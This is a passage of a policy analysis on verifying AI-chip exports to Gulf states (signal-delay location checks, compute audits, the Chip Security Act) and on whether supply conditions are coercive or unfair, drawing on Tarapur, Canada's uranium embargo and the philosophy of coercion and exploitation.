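The method also cannot locate chips in a crate or a warehouse, because they must be installed and connected to reply. Even then, it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the border in Johor Bahru.

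The advantage of signal delay is its low cost. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software on the chips would cost under $1 million and the network of servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not catch more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any of them. The results depend on CSET's assumptions about costs and smuggling patterns, but the number of scenarios makes the ranking fairly convincing. CSET recommends signal delay backed by a small number of physical inspections.

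On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the tool as combining signal delay with server data. Nvidia did not give a start date or say what would happen to a company that refused. It will also continue its own customer visits. These checks add capacity that BIS lacks, but Nvidia loses a customer whenever it finds a serious violation.

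### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The secretary could choose signal delay or periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that a cheat who knows when the auditors are coming can rearrange the evidence. This is a fair criticism of scheduled visits, but the word "periodic" would still allow Commerce to visit at short notice.

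The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites MIT Technology Review for his account. Nvidia did not comment, but its announcement later that month makes the industry's objection hard to defend for its newer chips.

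As of early December the bill was not law. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add three chip-export bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act was presumably one of the three, since reports in July and November had named it as a candidate, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

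### Who is using the chips?

Location checks do not show who is renting a chip remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, though Nvidia's tool weakens that argument.

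In a customer check, the exporter collects the names of owners, directors and major shareholders, asks where the chips will go and what they are for, and checks the names against American blacklists. This can expose a front company before the sale, but it does not show what happens to the chips afterwards. Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business might flag a small biology laboratory that wants an enormous amount of computing, but a well-funded cheat would buy or create a company with a more plausible reason for wanting the chips.

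An audit of computing use looks at what customers have actually done. Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records for billing, as Ansari notes, including how many chips a customer used and for how long. The auditor multiplies:

total operations = chips × peak speed of each × share of that speed actually used × seconds

BIS's November 2026 limit on renting to Chinese-headquartered companies without a licence is worth about 760 H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a format common in training. If a customer rented 760 of them for a year and achieved 40 percent of their peak speed, the total would be:

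760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations

BIS limits the computing power that a customer can use at one time, so a customer could stay within the limit and still train a substantial model by taking longer. European law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Only an audit over a longer period would show how much computation a customer had done in total.

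These audits can miss a customer that divides its work among several cloud companies, because each company sees only its own records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training a model. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who are trying to disguise their work.

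### What a check reveals about the recipient

The IAEA learns little about who buys a reactor's electricity by counting fuel assemblies. Checks on AI chips vary much more in what they reveal. Measuring signal delay gives the seller a chip's approximate location and can rule out the most worrying locations, without revealing anything about the data centre's customers. For checking location alone, this method gives the most assurance for the least exposure. A site visit reveals the building's layout, equipment and security arrangements, but only as they are on the day of the visit.

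Audits of computing use reveal the most about the buyer relative to the assurance they give the supplier. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, cloud companies would report each customer's total use to BIS or its accredited auditors twice a year. Reports from a company like G42 could show which Emirati ministries, banks and oil companies were building AI systems, and how quickly. In return, the supplier would get a check rated only "medium". But a location check cannot replace the audits, because the supplier's main worry about the Gulf is that Chinese customers will use the chips remotely.

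Enhanced customer checks also reveal more about the buyer than their "not invasive" rating suggests. Nobody enters the building, but the buyer has to tell the exporter who its owners are and how it plans to use the chips.

Remote checks spare the recipient an inspection visit, but the recipient must run the seller's software or rely on security features built into the seller's chips. It then has to trust that the software or chips send back only the data the seller has disclosed, and China has already objected to location features on similar grounds. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take this suspicion seriously, citing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries could jointly design the security parts of future chips and oversee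 their manufacture. This might eventually satisfy a cautious buyer, but it won't help with the chips Gulf states are buying now.

Outside auditors could help sooner, although BIS has no system for accrediting them yet. An auditor who read customers' records on site and reported only violations would protect the recipient much better than one who passed every record to Washington. A data centre that chose and paid its own auditor might get a lenient one, while an auditor who needed BIS's approval to stay in business would not seem neutral in Abu Dhabi. An international body would be more like the IAEA, but no government has created one for chips. Without one, BIS could still ask auditors to check only large customers and to report only whether any Chinese-headquartered company had exceeded the limit without a licence.

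## Is a condition of supply an offer or a threat?

Recipients who dislike a supplier's terms often call them coercive, and suppliers usually reply that nobody has to buy. When American regulators refused a fuel shipment for Tarapur, an Indian power station, in the late 1970s, an editorial now in the Girilal Jain Archive was headlined *US blackmail*.

The charge rests on three premises:

1. The recipient needs the goods.
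2. The supplier will withhold them unless the recipient accepts scrutiny.
3. The recipient has no acceptable alternative.

It concludes from these that the recipient's consent is not free. If so, the recipient's signature is weak evidence that the terms are fair.

### Testing the premises

A country that depends little on a supplier overall can still have a region that badly needs the supplier's goods. Shortly before President Carter visited India in January 1978, an ambassador warned that Gujarat could face blackouts if a fuel licence for Tarapur did not come through, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But *U. S. -India safeguards dispute* calls India's dependence on American nuclear supplies "almost negligible", since the United States had supplied only one of the country's 15 major nuclear facilities. The two accounts are compatible because people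 in Gujarat needed the electricity, but most of the nuclear programme that Washington wanted to inspect could carry on without American fuel.

A buyer's need also grows after a purchase. A government choosing between a reactor and a gas plant can do without the reactor, but once it has built one, it needs fuel for it.

The second premise is true of any condition the supplier means to enforce. But suppliers sometimes back down, usually because they fear losing the sale. Canada sold India reactors in the 1950s and 1960s with weak safeguards or almost none. A Canadian official quoted in Bratt's *CANDU or CANDon't* (1998) recalled the commercial staff arguing that "if we didn't give the Indians what they wanted, they'd get it elsewhere".

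The third premise depends heavily on the word "acceptable". A more expensive reactor, a slower chip and a coal plant are all still alternatives, even if a buyer calls them unacceptable. The premise is most plausible for a finished reactor that only one supplier is willing to fuel.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Suppose a patient with gangrene needs a surgeon, the surgeon won't operate until the patient agrees to an amputation, and the alternative is death. We still treat the patient's consent as valid, because the surgeon did not cause the gangrene and is not threatening to do anything wrong if the patient refuses. A robber with a gun also leaves his victim one sensible choice, but he created the danger. So the argument needs a further premise about what the supplier is doing to the recipient.

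### Worse off than what?

The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers in a 1969 essay by comparing each with the normal and expected course of events. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than that if they refuse, while an offer proposes to make them better off than that if they accept. Scott Anderson notes in *Coercive Wage Offers* that most later scholars have tied coercion to threats and held that offers cannot coerce.

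Philosophers call the situation used for comparison the baseline. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* distinguishes the predicted baseline, which is what would probably have happened, from the moral baseline, which is what ought to have happened. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave can expect, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. When the two baselines differ, Nozick was inclined to use the one the recipient would prefer.

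Another of Nozick's examples is closer to the trade in fuel and chips. A dealer who regularly sells an addict drugs for $20 announces that from now on he will sell only if the addict first beats someone up. Nozick counts this as a threat because the addict could expect the usual supply on the usual terms, whereas the same proposal from a stranger would be an offer.

But expectations alone can't settle every case. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a less attractive offer.

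Alan Wertheimer argued in a 1987 book that the answer depends on what the recipient is entitled to. In his view, a proposal is coercive when it would leave the recipient with less than it has a right to, and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. For example, if a passer-by demands $10,000 to save a drowning swimmer, the demand is a threat if the passer-by has a duty to help and a harsh offer otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer did not think a single baseline for comparison suited every purpose. That seems sensible here, since a lawyer asking whether an agreement is valid may need a different baseline from a voter asking whether an ally behaved decently.

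The entitlement view has the awkward consequence that a supplier acting within its rights can never coerce anyone, however desperate the buyer. In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) objected to the same consequence for workers who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation. He looked instead at whether the person making the offer had kept the other from something better. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, strands him on an island and then coerces him by offering him a poor job there. A second owner, who was already on the island and had no part in the kidnapping, may exploit the worker by offering the same job but does not coerce him.

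A supplier that sets terms only for the reactors it sells resembles the second owner, but one that also persuades its rivals to stop offering easier terms has something in common with the first.

### Does Article IV include a right to buy?

A nuclear buyer that claims it is entitled to supply would most obviously cite Article IV of the NPT, which recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy. If that right includes being sold reactors and fuel, a supplier that demands extra inspections first is withholding something it owes. If the right is only a freedom to build and run peaceful plants, the supplier is offering something it was free to keep.

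In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) reports that developing countries have argued that the "fullest possible exchange" promised in Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty means full access to fuel-cycle technology. In May 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) claimed a right to a complete national fuel cycle and complained that some states had made such activities "conditional on irrelevant parameters".

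The American position is almost the opposite. Speaking for the United States at the 2005 treaty review conference, Ford (2005) argued in *NPT Article IV* that the words "fullest possible" allow for limits and that the treaty "establishes no right to receive any particular nuclear technology".

The negotiating history supports Ford on the main point. According to Goodman, some governments wanted the text to specify a right to fuel-cycle technology and a duty to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt their amendments. The United States also made clear at the time that the article would not override export laws or compel anyone to sell. Goodman spent 30 years in the State Department and is not a neutral witness. But the drafters considered a duty to supply and left it out, so it is hard to find one in the text.

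Still, the parties did "undertake to facilitate" exchange, and that promise must rule something out. A reasonable reading is that suppliers may refuse a sale or attach conditions to it only for reasons related to the spread of weapons. Asking for an Additional Protocol would then be consistent with Article IV, but President Trump's demand that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel would be much harder to defend.

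Ford would give suppliers more discretion than that, since he says they must also consider "their own national requirements". The disagreement is old, and SIPRI (2025) calls differing interpretations of the right of access a major feature of the parties' discussions.

Article IV gives states little basis for objecting to the full-scope safeguards rule. The rule mainly affects states that never joined the treaty and so cannot invoke the article, and non-nuclear-weapon members must already accept such safeguards.

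Giving up enrichment is more serious, because the treaty generally permits enrichment under safeguards. Goodman notes that the United States told other governments this during the negotiations. A supplier that requires a treaty member to renounce enrichment is asking it to give up a freedom it has. But people often give up freedoms in a bargain, for example when an employee accepts money not to work for a competitor. On Wertheimer's view, the supplier's proposal becomes a threat only if the buyer was entitled to the goods without giving anything up.

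### What can a chip buyer claim?

No treaty recognises a right to advanced computing as the NPT does for peaceful nuclear energy, so a Gulf company that wants AI chips starts with a weaker claim than a state that wants a reactor. It could try to strengthen that claim on perhaps three other grounds.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules broadly forbid governments to restrict exports but make exceptions for essential security interests. The exceptions explicitly cover fissionable materials, but a government would have to defend chip controls under other headings, such as supplies for military establishments or emergencies in international relations. China challenged American chip controls at the organization in December 2022, and the United States answered that trade judges should not review its security decisions. Even if a complaint stopped a government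 from blocking sales, companies would not be obliged to sell.

Because Nvidia wants to sell, a chip buyer can often argue that the US government is blocking a deal that both sides would willingly make, which sounds like Zimmerman's kind of coercion. But governments have long controlled exports of dangerous goods, and few people think a willing seller settles the matter. The buyer's argument is stronger when the government uses its control to obtain something unrelated to the danger, such as investment.

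Promises are another possible source. The United States has promised the UAE continued access to chips if it meets the security terms. If the UAE meets them and Washington then adds new demands, the UAE can fairly say it is getting less than it was promised. The 2027 ownership deadline for G42 is a poor example of this, however, because BIS set it in the same rule that gave G42 its approval.

The buyer might also point to its dependence on the supplier. A chip buyer is less exposed to a cutoff than a reactor owner. If supply stops, installed chips will keep running, although they will fall behind newer ones, whereas a reactor without new fuel eventually has to shut down.

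### When every seller asks for the same thing

A buyer's alternatives may change because of what other sellers do. Suppose a shipment is worth 10 to a buyer, measured in any unit it likes. One supplier insists on scrutiny. A rival sells something inferior, worth 6, with no conditions. The buyer accepts the scrutiny only if

10 − cost of scrutiny ≥ value of the best alternative

While the rival sells without the condition, the buyer will accept scrutiny that imposes a burden of up to 4. If the rival adopts the same condition, as the nuclear suppliers did together in 1992, the buyer's best alternative is to go without, which is worth 1. It will then accept a burden of up to 9.

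| Cost of scrutiny | While the rival sells without conditions | After every seller adopts the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accepts and ends with 7 | Accepts and ends with 7 |
| 5 | Buys from the rival and ends with 6 | Accepts and ends with 5 |
| 8 | Buys from the rival and ends with 6 | Accepts and ends with 2 |
| 9.5 | Buys from the rival and ends with 6 | Goes without and ends with 1 |

The buyer signs willingly at a cost of 8, since 2 is better than 1, but it is still 4 worse off than before the sellers agreed. An observer who saw only the signature might conclude that the arrangement had made everyone better off.

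The political scientist Lloyd Gruber made this argument about international institutions in *Ruling the World* (2000). In his account, a few powerful states can go ahead without the rest and remove the old situation as an option. The others then join because being left out would be worse, even though they would have preferred that the arrangement had never existed. This differed from the usual theory, which held that states join an arrangement because they expect to gain from it. One of his cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. He argues that Mexico's leaders would have preferred the situation before the United States and Canada made their own trade deal, but once that deal existed, Mexico risked losing trade and investment by staying outside.

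In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insight into why states join such institutions but disputes his explanation of why states now so seldom band together against a stronger power. This question matters for supply too, because buyers who refused a supplier's conditions together would have more bargaining power than any one buyer alone.

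The numbers also help to explain why suppliers want other suppliers to set similar conditions. While a rival sells on easier terms, a supplier that imposes a burden of more than 4 on the buyer merely loses the sale. When Canada began requiring full-scope safeguards in December 1976, it said it was ready to accept "the commercial consequences of being clearly ahead of other suppliers" (IAEA, *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy*, 1977). In the same statement, it called on other exporters to review their policies.

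Gruber's argument does not show that every common condition harms buyers. In the table, scrutiny that lowers the buyer's payoff by 3 leaves it as well off as before. The table also leaves out what a buyer gains when its neighbours accept inspection. If scrutiny lowers the buyer's payoff by 5 but the inspection of a hostile neighbour adds 3, the buyer ends with 8, which is more than the rival's old offer of 6. The buyers who lose are mainly those who place little value on having their neighbours inspected or find inspection very burdensome.

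Whether the buyer who ends with 2 has been coerced depends on which account of coercion one accepts. Wertheimer would ask whether the buyer had a right to the rival's easier terms. Usually it had none, just as shoppers have no right to last year's prices. Zimmerman would ask who removed those terms. If the first supplier persuaded the rival to withdraw them, Zimmerman would have grounds to call the result coercive, although the supplier may still have had good reason to do it.

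### Fuel for Tarapur

Suppliers have the most difficulty defending a change in terms when the buyer already depends on the supply. At Tarapur, the contract itself made the buyer dependent.

In a 1963 agreement, the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur's two reactors needed for 30 years, up to a fixed total, and India agreed to use no other enriched uranium there. The agreement, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), put the American fuel and the station under safeguards, but not the rest of India's programme. India stated for the record that it accepted safeguards on the equipment because the station would run only on American fuel.

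The 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act required full-scope safeguards after a grace period. Joseph Nye, President Carter's non-proliferation official, had already told Indian officials that India would have to accept the safeguards within two years or the two countries would disengage "as amicably as possible", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Consulate General in Bombay to the Department of State*.

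Carter approved two more shipments in June 1980, overruling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could stop them only if both houses objected. The House voted against them by 298 to 98, but the Senate allowed them by 48 to 46 after Carter called wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. To win that vote, the administration had promised that the full-scope rule would apply to all later applications.

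The two governments discussed the dispute that October. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* reports that Eric Gonsalves, the senior Indian official, warned that delay could amount to default and said India could not accept full-scope safeguards. He also complained that the United States limited India to one year's stock of fresh fuel, while West Germany and Japan held enough for seven or eight years. Thomas Pickering of the State Department answered that the United States was imposing "no new conditions." His answer was defensible for the shipment then due but hard to reconcile with the promise about later shipments, even though the president could in theory waive the rule.

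India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963 (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). The agreement's wording supports his argument. Its article on equipment makes exports subject to American laws and licence requirements, but expressly excludes nuclear fuel. Its article on fuel provides only that the United States "will sell" it, on terms set out in a contract.

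The best American defence is India's 1974 nuclear test, which gave the United States a good new reason to want wider inspection. But the plutonium came from a different reactor, so the test did not show that India had broken the terms for Tarapur.

The United States was making a threat on both Nozick's baseline and Wertheimer's, because India could expect the fuel under an arrangement that had run for years and had been promised it by treaty. But India never accepted full-scope safeguards, and in Nozick's account a threat is coercion only if the recipient gives in. Tarapur is better described as a failed attempt at coercion.

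India could resist partly because a supplier that cuts off a buyer may lose control over what it has already sold. In June 1980 Warren Christopher, the US deputy secretary of state, told Congress that if it blocked the fuel, India would probably consider itself free of its obligations. It might then reprocess the American fuel it already held. The Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981) records a member reading a press report of this testimony to parliament.

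By April 1981 American officials were offering no hope of further fuel and suggesting ending the agreement by consent. In July 1982 they proposed that France take over the supply under the 1963 terms. France accepted India's position on reprocessing but wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993. The governments eventually settled, and France supplied the fuel until the agreement expired in 1993. France then declined to continue without full-scope safeguards.

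If suppliers could never tighten old contracts, they would be stuck with safeguards that events had shown to be weak, and they would probably sign shorter contracts. The French arrangement suggests a fair way to change terms, in which a supplier that wants to leave first helps the buyer find another source. Similarly, under the 1963 agreement, if the United States and India failed to agree on IAEA safeguards, the United States could not terminate without giving India enough notice to arrange another source of power.

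### Canada stops its uranium

Canada used the same kind of pressure on much richer customers. After India's test, Canada decided in December 1974 that buyers would need its consent before reprocessing Canadian uranium or enriching it to high levels. Japan and the European Community had not agreed after two years of talks, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. Canada stopped shipments to both around the start of 1977.

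Klein's *Canada's part in providing the Federal Republic of Germany with nuclear fuels* (1976) reports that West Germany had bought about a quarter of its natural uranium from Canada between 1960 and 1975, and expected Canada to meet 30 percent of its contracted needs up to 1986. By February 1977, West Germany was said to be in difficulties, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord*, which predicted a settlement soon. But the European Community was still protesting against Canada's uranium ban in June, according to the European Community Information Service's *EC urges Canada to rethink uranium ban* (1977).

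Japan gave way within months. The Europeans held out for about a year and got better terms, set out in letters of 16 January 1978 in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978). They accepted stricter safeguards and agreed that reprocessing would need conditions settled in writing. Canada had wanted a veto, but for the time being those conditions required the Europeans only to notify it in advance and consult it.

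Canada had announced its full-scope rule only days before the embargo. The rule covered future contracts, so a customer who disliked it could decline to sign, whereas the embargo held back uranium that customers had already contracted for. On Nozick's account, the rule was a poorer offer and the embargo was a threat, which partly succeeded.

Europe and Japan could withstand the disruption better than most buyers, which makes the case less troubling than Tarapur. But it also shows that wealth and friendship with the supplier do not protect a buyer with a large shortfall in supply. The following year, under the new American law, the Community had to agree by a deadline to talks on revised safeguards or risk losing American uranium as well, as NZPA-Reuter's *Confidence on supply of uranium* reported.

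### What the law forbids

International law defines coercion narrowly. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. At the conference that adopted the convention, a group of developing countries proposed an amendment to include economic and political pressure in "force". Western governments objected that this would put too many treaties in doubt, and the sponsors did not press the amendment to a vote. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic pressure, but the declaration does not make a treaty void. A nuclear agreement that a state signs because it badly needs fuel is therefore valid.

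The leading judgment on trade cut-offs is ICJ (1986), from Nicaragua's case against the United States in the International Court of Justice. The United States had ended economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and then imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these measures together violated the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The court disagreed, reasoning that a state may generally stop trading with another when it chooses, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue. But it held that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty on friendship and commerce between the two countries.

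The court ruled only on the measures before it, so harsher pressure might be unlawful. But for ordinary conditions of supply, the result is close to Wertheimer's view. The test is whether the supplier had already promised the goods.

India had such a promise. The Vienna Convention also bars a state from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. Neither India nor the United States has joined the convention, but lawyers widely regard that rule as binding on all states. India therefore had a good case that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement, or soon would, but the agreement provided no tribunal to hear it.

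The European buyers got better terms in 1978. The letters they exchanged with Canada let either side take a dispute to three arbitrators whose decision would bind both, and barred each side from using the agreement for commercial advantage. The UAE's published chip framework with the United States contains neither protection.

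## Is one-sided scrutiny a fair exchange?

On Wertheimer's account, a supplier that owes the buyer nothing makes an offer, not a threat, so it can't coerce the buyer. But the terms may still be unfair, and a government that signs freely and gains from the deal can have good reason to resent them.

### When both sides gain

A man meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. He didn't strand her there, and she pays gladly because otherwise she might die. Most people would still say he took unfair advantage of her, which philosophers call exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that an exploited person can be better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one.

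It is harder to say what a fair deal would be. Splitting the gain equally works for an old television. If the seller would take $50 and the buyer would pay $100, a price of $75 leaves each of them $25 better off. But if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she keeps about 99.9 percent of the gain from the water, so judging the deal by an equal split would make her the exploiter. A reactor may also be worth far more to the country that runs it for decades than to the company that builds it. A large gain for the recipient therefore doesn't show that the terms are fair.

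Wertheimer instead judged fairness by the price in a competitive market where neither side can exploit the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. The philosopher John Locke argued similarly in 1695 that a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a port short of food, if that was the going rate there, but could not fairly charge a captain in distress £5,000 for a £100 anchor.

This market test suits prices better than inspection. Competition keeps prices down, but it also gives sellers a reason to drop inspections, which would leave the buyer's neighbours to bear the danger. Inspection also benefits countries other than the seller. The water seller keeps the $1,000, but if inspection leaves a buyer 3 units worse off and reduces the danger to other countries by 5, the supplier gets only its share of the added safety. A supplier that demands investment in its own economy is more like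 the water seller, although the buyer may earn a return on the money.

### The supplier could have refused

Philosophers use the term "non-worseness claim" for the idea that selling on hard terms cannot be worse than not selling at all. The claim applies only if the seller has a right to refuse, both sides consent and gain, and the deal harms nobody else.

In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, Ferguson (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He accepts that unfair terms normally wrong the weaker party, but argues that by validly consenting, that party waives its claim to better terms, much as a smoker's consent waives any complaint about buying something harmful. He also sees a puzzle in the usual view that nobody has to deal with you but anyone who does must deal fairly. If your interests are strong enough to give you a right to a fair deal, they should also give you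 a right to some deal, because having none is worse for you than having an unfair one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim, which holds that a deal both sides benefit from and consent to can't be morally worse than no deal. The claim fits strategic goods badly. Reactors and AI chips can harm people outside the sale. Nuclear suppliers in the NPT have promised to facilitate peaceful trade, so they can be blamed for refusing a safe buyer without a reason. A government consents on behalf of people who had no say. G42's chairman is also his country's national security adviser, so the terms he accepts may suit the company better than the country.

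The objection does show that banning hard terms could hurt the buyer by leaving it with nothing. An unfair condition is usually a reason to bargain for a better one rather than to stop the sale.

### Should the supplier accept inspection too?

The simplest standard of fairness is reciprocity, which would require suppliers to accept whatever they ask of others. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites but keep their military sites closed.

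Full reciprocity in nuclear inspections would achieve little. The United States already has thousands of bombs, so inspectors checking for diversion at a power station in Ohio would find almost nothing. A Japanese fuel maker could object that it bears the cost of inspections and the risk to its trade secrets, while its American competitors mostly do not. That is a good reason to share the cost, but not to add inspections that would reveal so little.

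Reciprocity makes more sense for chips, because a dangerous AI model could come from the supplier's own data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement under which members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The exporting countries would follow the same safeguards. They would record who owns each chip, starting with reports from six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. To protect trade secrets, inspectors at the largest data centres might check only a few randomly chosen chips or racks.

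Belfield concedes that critics could still accuse the scheme of creating an "unfair divide", as they do the NPT, and thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia "could chafe" at limits on their access. He also thinks the agency is more likely to be made up of US allies, without China. Even so, his proposal would remove the complaint that only buyers have to accept scrutiny.

The United States could offer a more modest kind of reciprocity without admitting foreign inspectors. Its November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies is an export rule, so it doesn't cover chips that never leave the country. If it is dangerous for a data centre in Abu Dhabi to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it is presumably dangerous for one in Virginia too. The United States could apply the same limit at home and have its own officials enforce it.

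### Like terms for like risks

Buyers that pose similar risks could reasonably expect similar terms. This is hard to reconcile with the terms Gulf states have received, since the UAE accepted stricter nuclear terms than Saudi Arabia but has easier terms for chips. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the UAE's chip terms, and doubts that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last.

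Bargaining theory helps to explain why terms diverge. The mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would choose the split that maximises the product of their gains, with each side's gain measured against what it would have without a deal. In simple cases, each side gets the value of its alternative plus half of whatever is left:

buyer's share = buyer's alternative + (total − buyer's alternative − supplier's alternative) ÷ 2

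In a deal worth 10 in total, where the supplier's alternative is worth 2, the formula gives 7 to a buyer with a rival offer worth 6. If the same buyer's only alternative is to go without, which is worth 1, it gets 4.5. The buyer gets less because its alternative is worse, even though the risk is the same. This fits Saudi Arabia's easier nuclear terms, since it could buy reactors elsewhere. But the formula predicts what bargainers will agree to, and takes their starting positions as given. It would also give a poor price to a burglary victim who has to sell a phone quickly, which few people would call fair.

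Under strict equality, suppliers would have to extend every concession to all buyers, so they would make fewer concessions and could not try out a new arrangement with one country first. It is also hard to say which buyers are alike. The UAE has a resident American export control officer and, according to BIS, is a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, but it also has some of the busiest ports in the region.

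The supplier could reasonably treat buyers differently if it based its decisions on risk and published conditions that other buyers could try to meet. Humain could then read what G42 had done to earn its approval and do the same, which it couldn't do if the supplier published only a list of names.

### What the buyer gets back

A recipient accepts monitoring at the start but gets most of its return later. By July 2026, G42 had spent years changing its suppliers and security to get AI chips, but it had received only a "first batch."

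Gulf governments may also have wanted protection. Just Security mentions speculation that they invested in American AI to secure Washington's support even after the oil runs out. When war later broke out, Iran responded to American and Israeli strikes by attacking the Gulf monarchies. Data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July.

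The war also weakened the economic case for building in the UAE. In a model that Just Security describes, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. Adding a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5 percent of the capital spent makes building in the UAE less profitable than building in the United States. G42 could meet every term and still get much less than it expected, partly because of a war that its supplier was fighting.

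The United States could fairly answer that a chip seller doesn't insure its customers against missiles. But the seller does control delivery. Belfield observes that the best chips are hard to stockpile because new generations replace them within years or even months. A buyer that accepts permanent monitoring for one shipment therefore depends on the supplier to keep selling.

Monitoring should continue even if supply stops, because the chips already delivered are just as dangerous as before. Compensating the buyer, or helping it find another seller, would be a better remedy than letting the buyer end the monitoring.

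The UAE's wealth makes unfair terms less urgent than they would be for a poor country, but doesn't make them fair. Some philosophers hold that a deal is fair if it meets the weaker party's basic needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a rich person selling a yacht can still get an unfairly low price.

### What does the demand have to do with the danger?

A demand is relevant if it makes some specific harm from the goods less likely. Seals on a fuel store and checks on a data centre's customers clearly meet this test. A demand for friendship is harder to judge. A supplier can sensibly trust an ally more than a stranger, but a country that is a reliable partner against one of the supplier's enemies can still do business with another.

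In the preamble to its July 2026 rule, BIS gave several reasons for letting approved Emirati buyers receive AI chips without a licence. The table compares these reasons with the main American worry, that Chinese companies might get or use the chips.

| Reason in the Federal Register text | Bearing on Chinese access |
|---|---|
| The UAE's export controls, and its work with American officials to monitor trade | Direct |
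| The UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 | Indirect, since the partnership may give the UAE more to lose |
| Its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran | Slight |
| Its investment in the United States, "valued at over $1 trillion" | None |
| Its position as a global commercial and logistics hub | Possibly negative, since busy trade routes make diversion easier |

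Besides chips, the rule eases exports of some military equipment and satellites, and the defence partnership is plainly relevant to those.

BIS listed investment and help in the war among its reasons for treating the UAE well, without making either a formal condition. Other governments that want chips will read that list, and they may conclude that money and military support count alongside good controls.

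### Emirati money in a Trump family company

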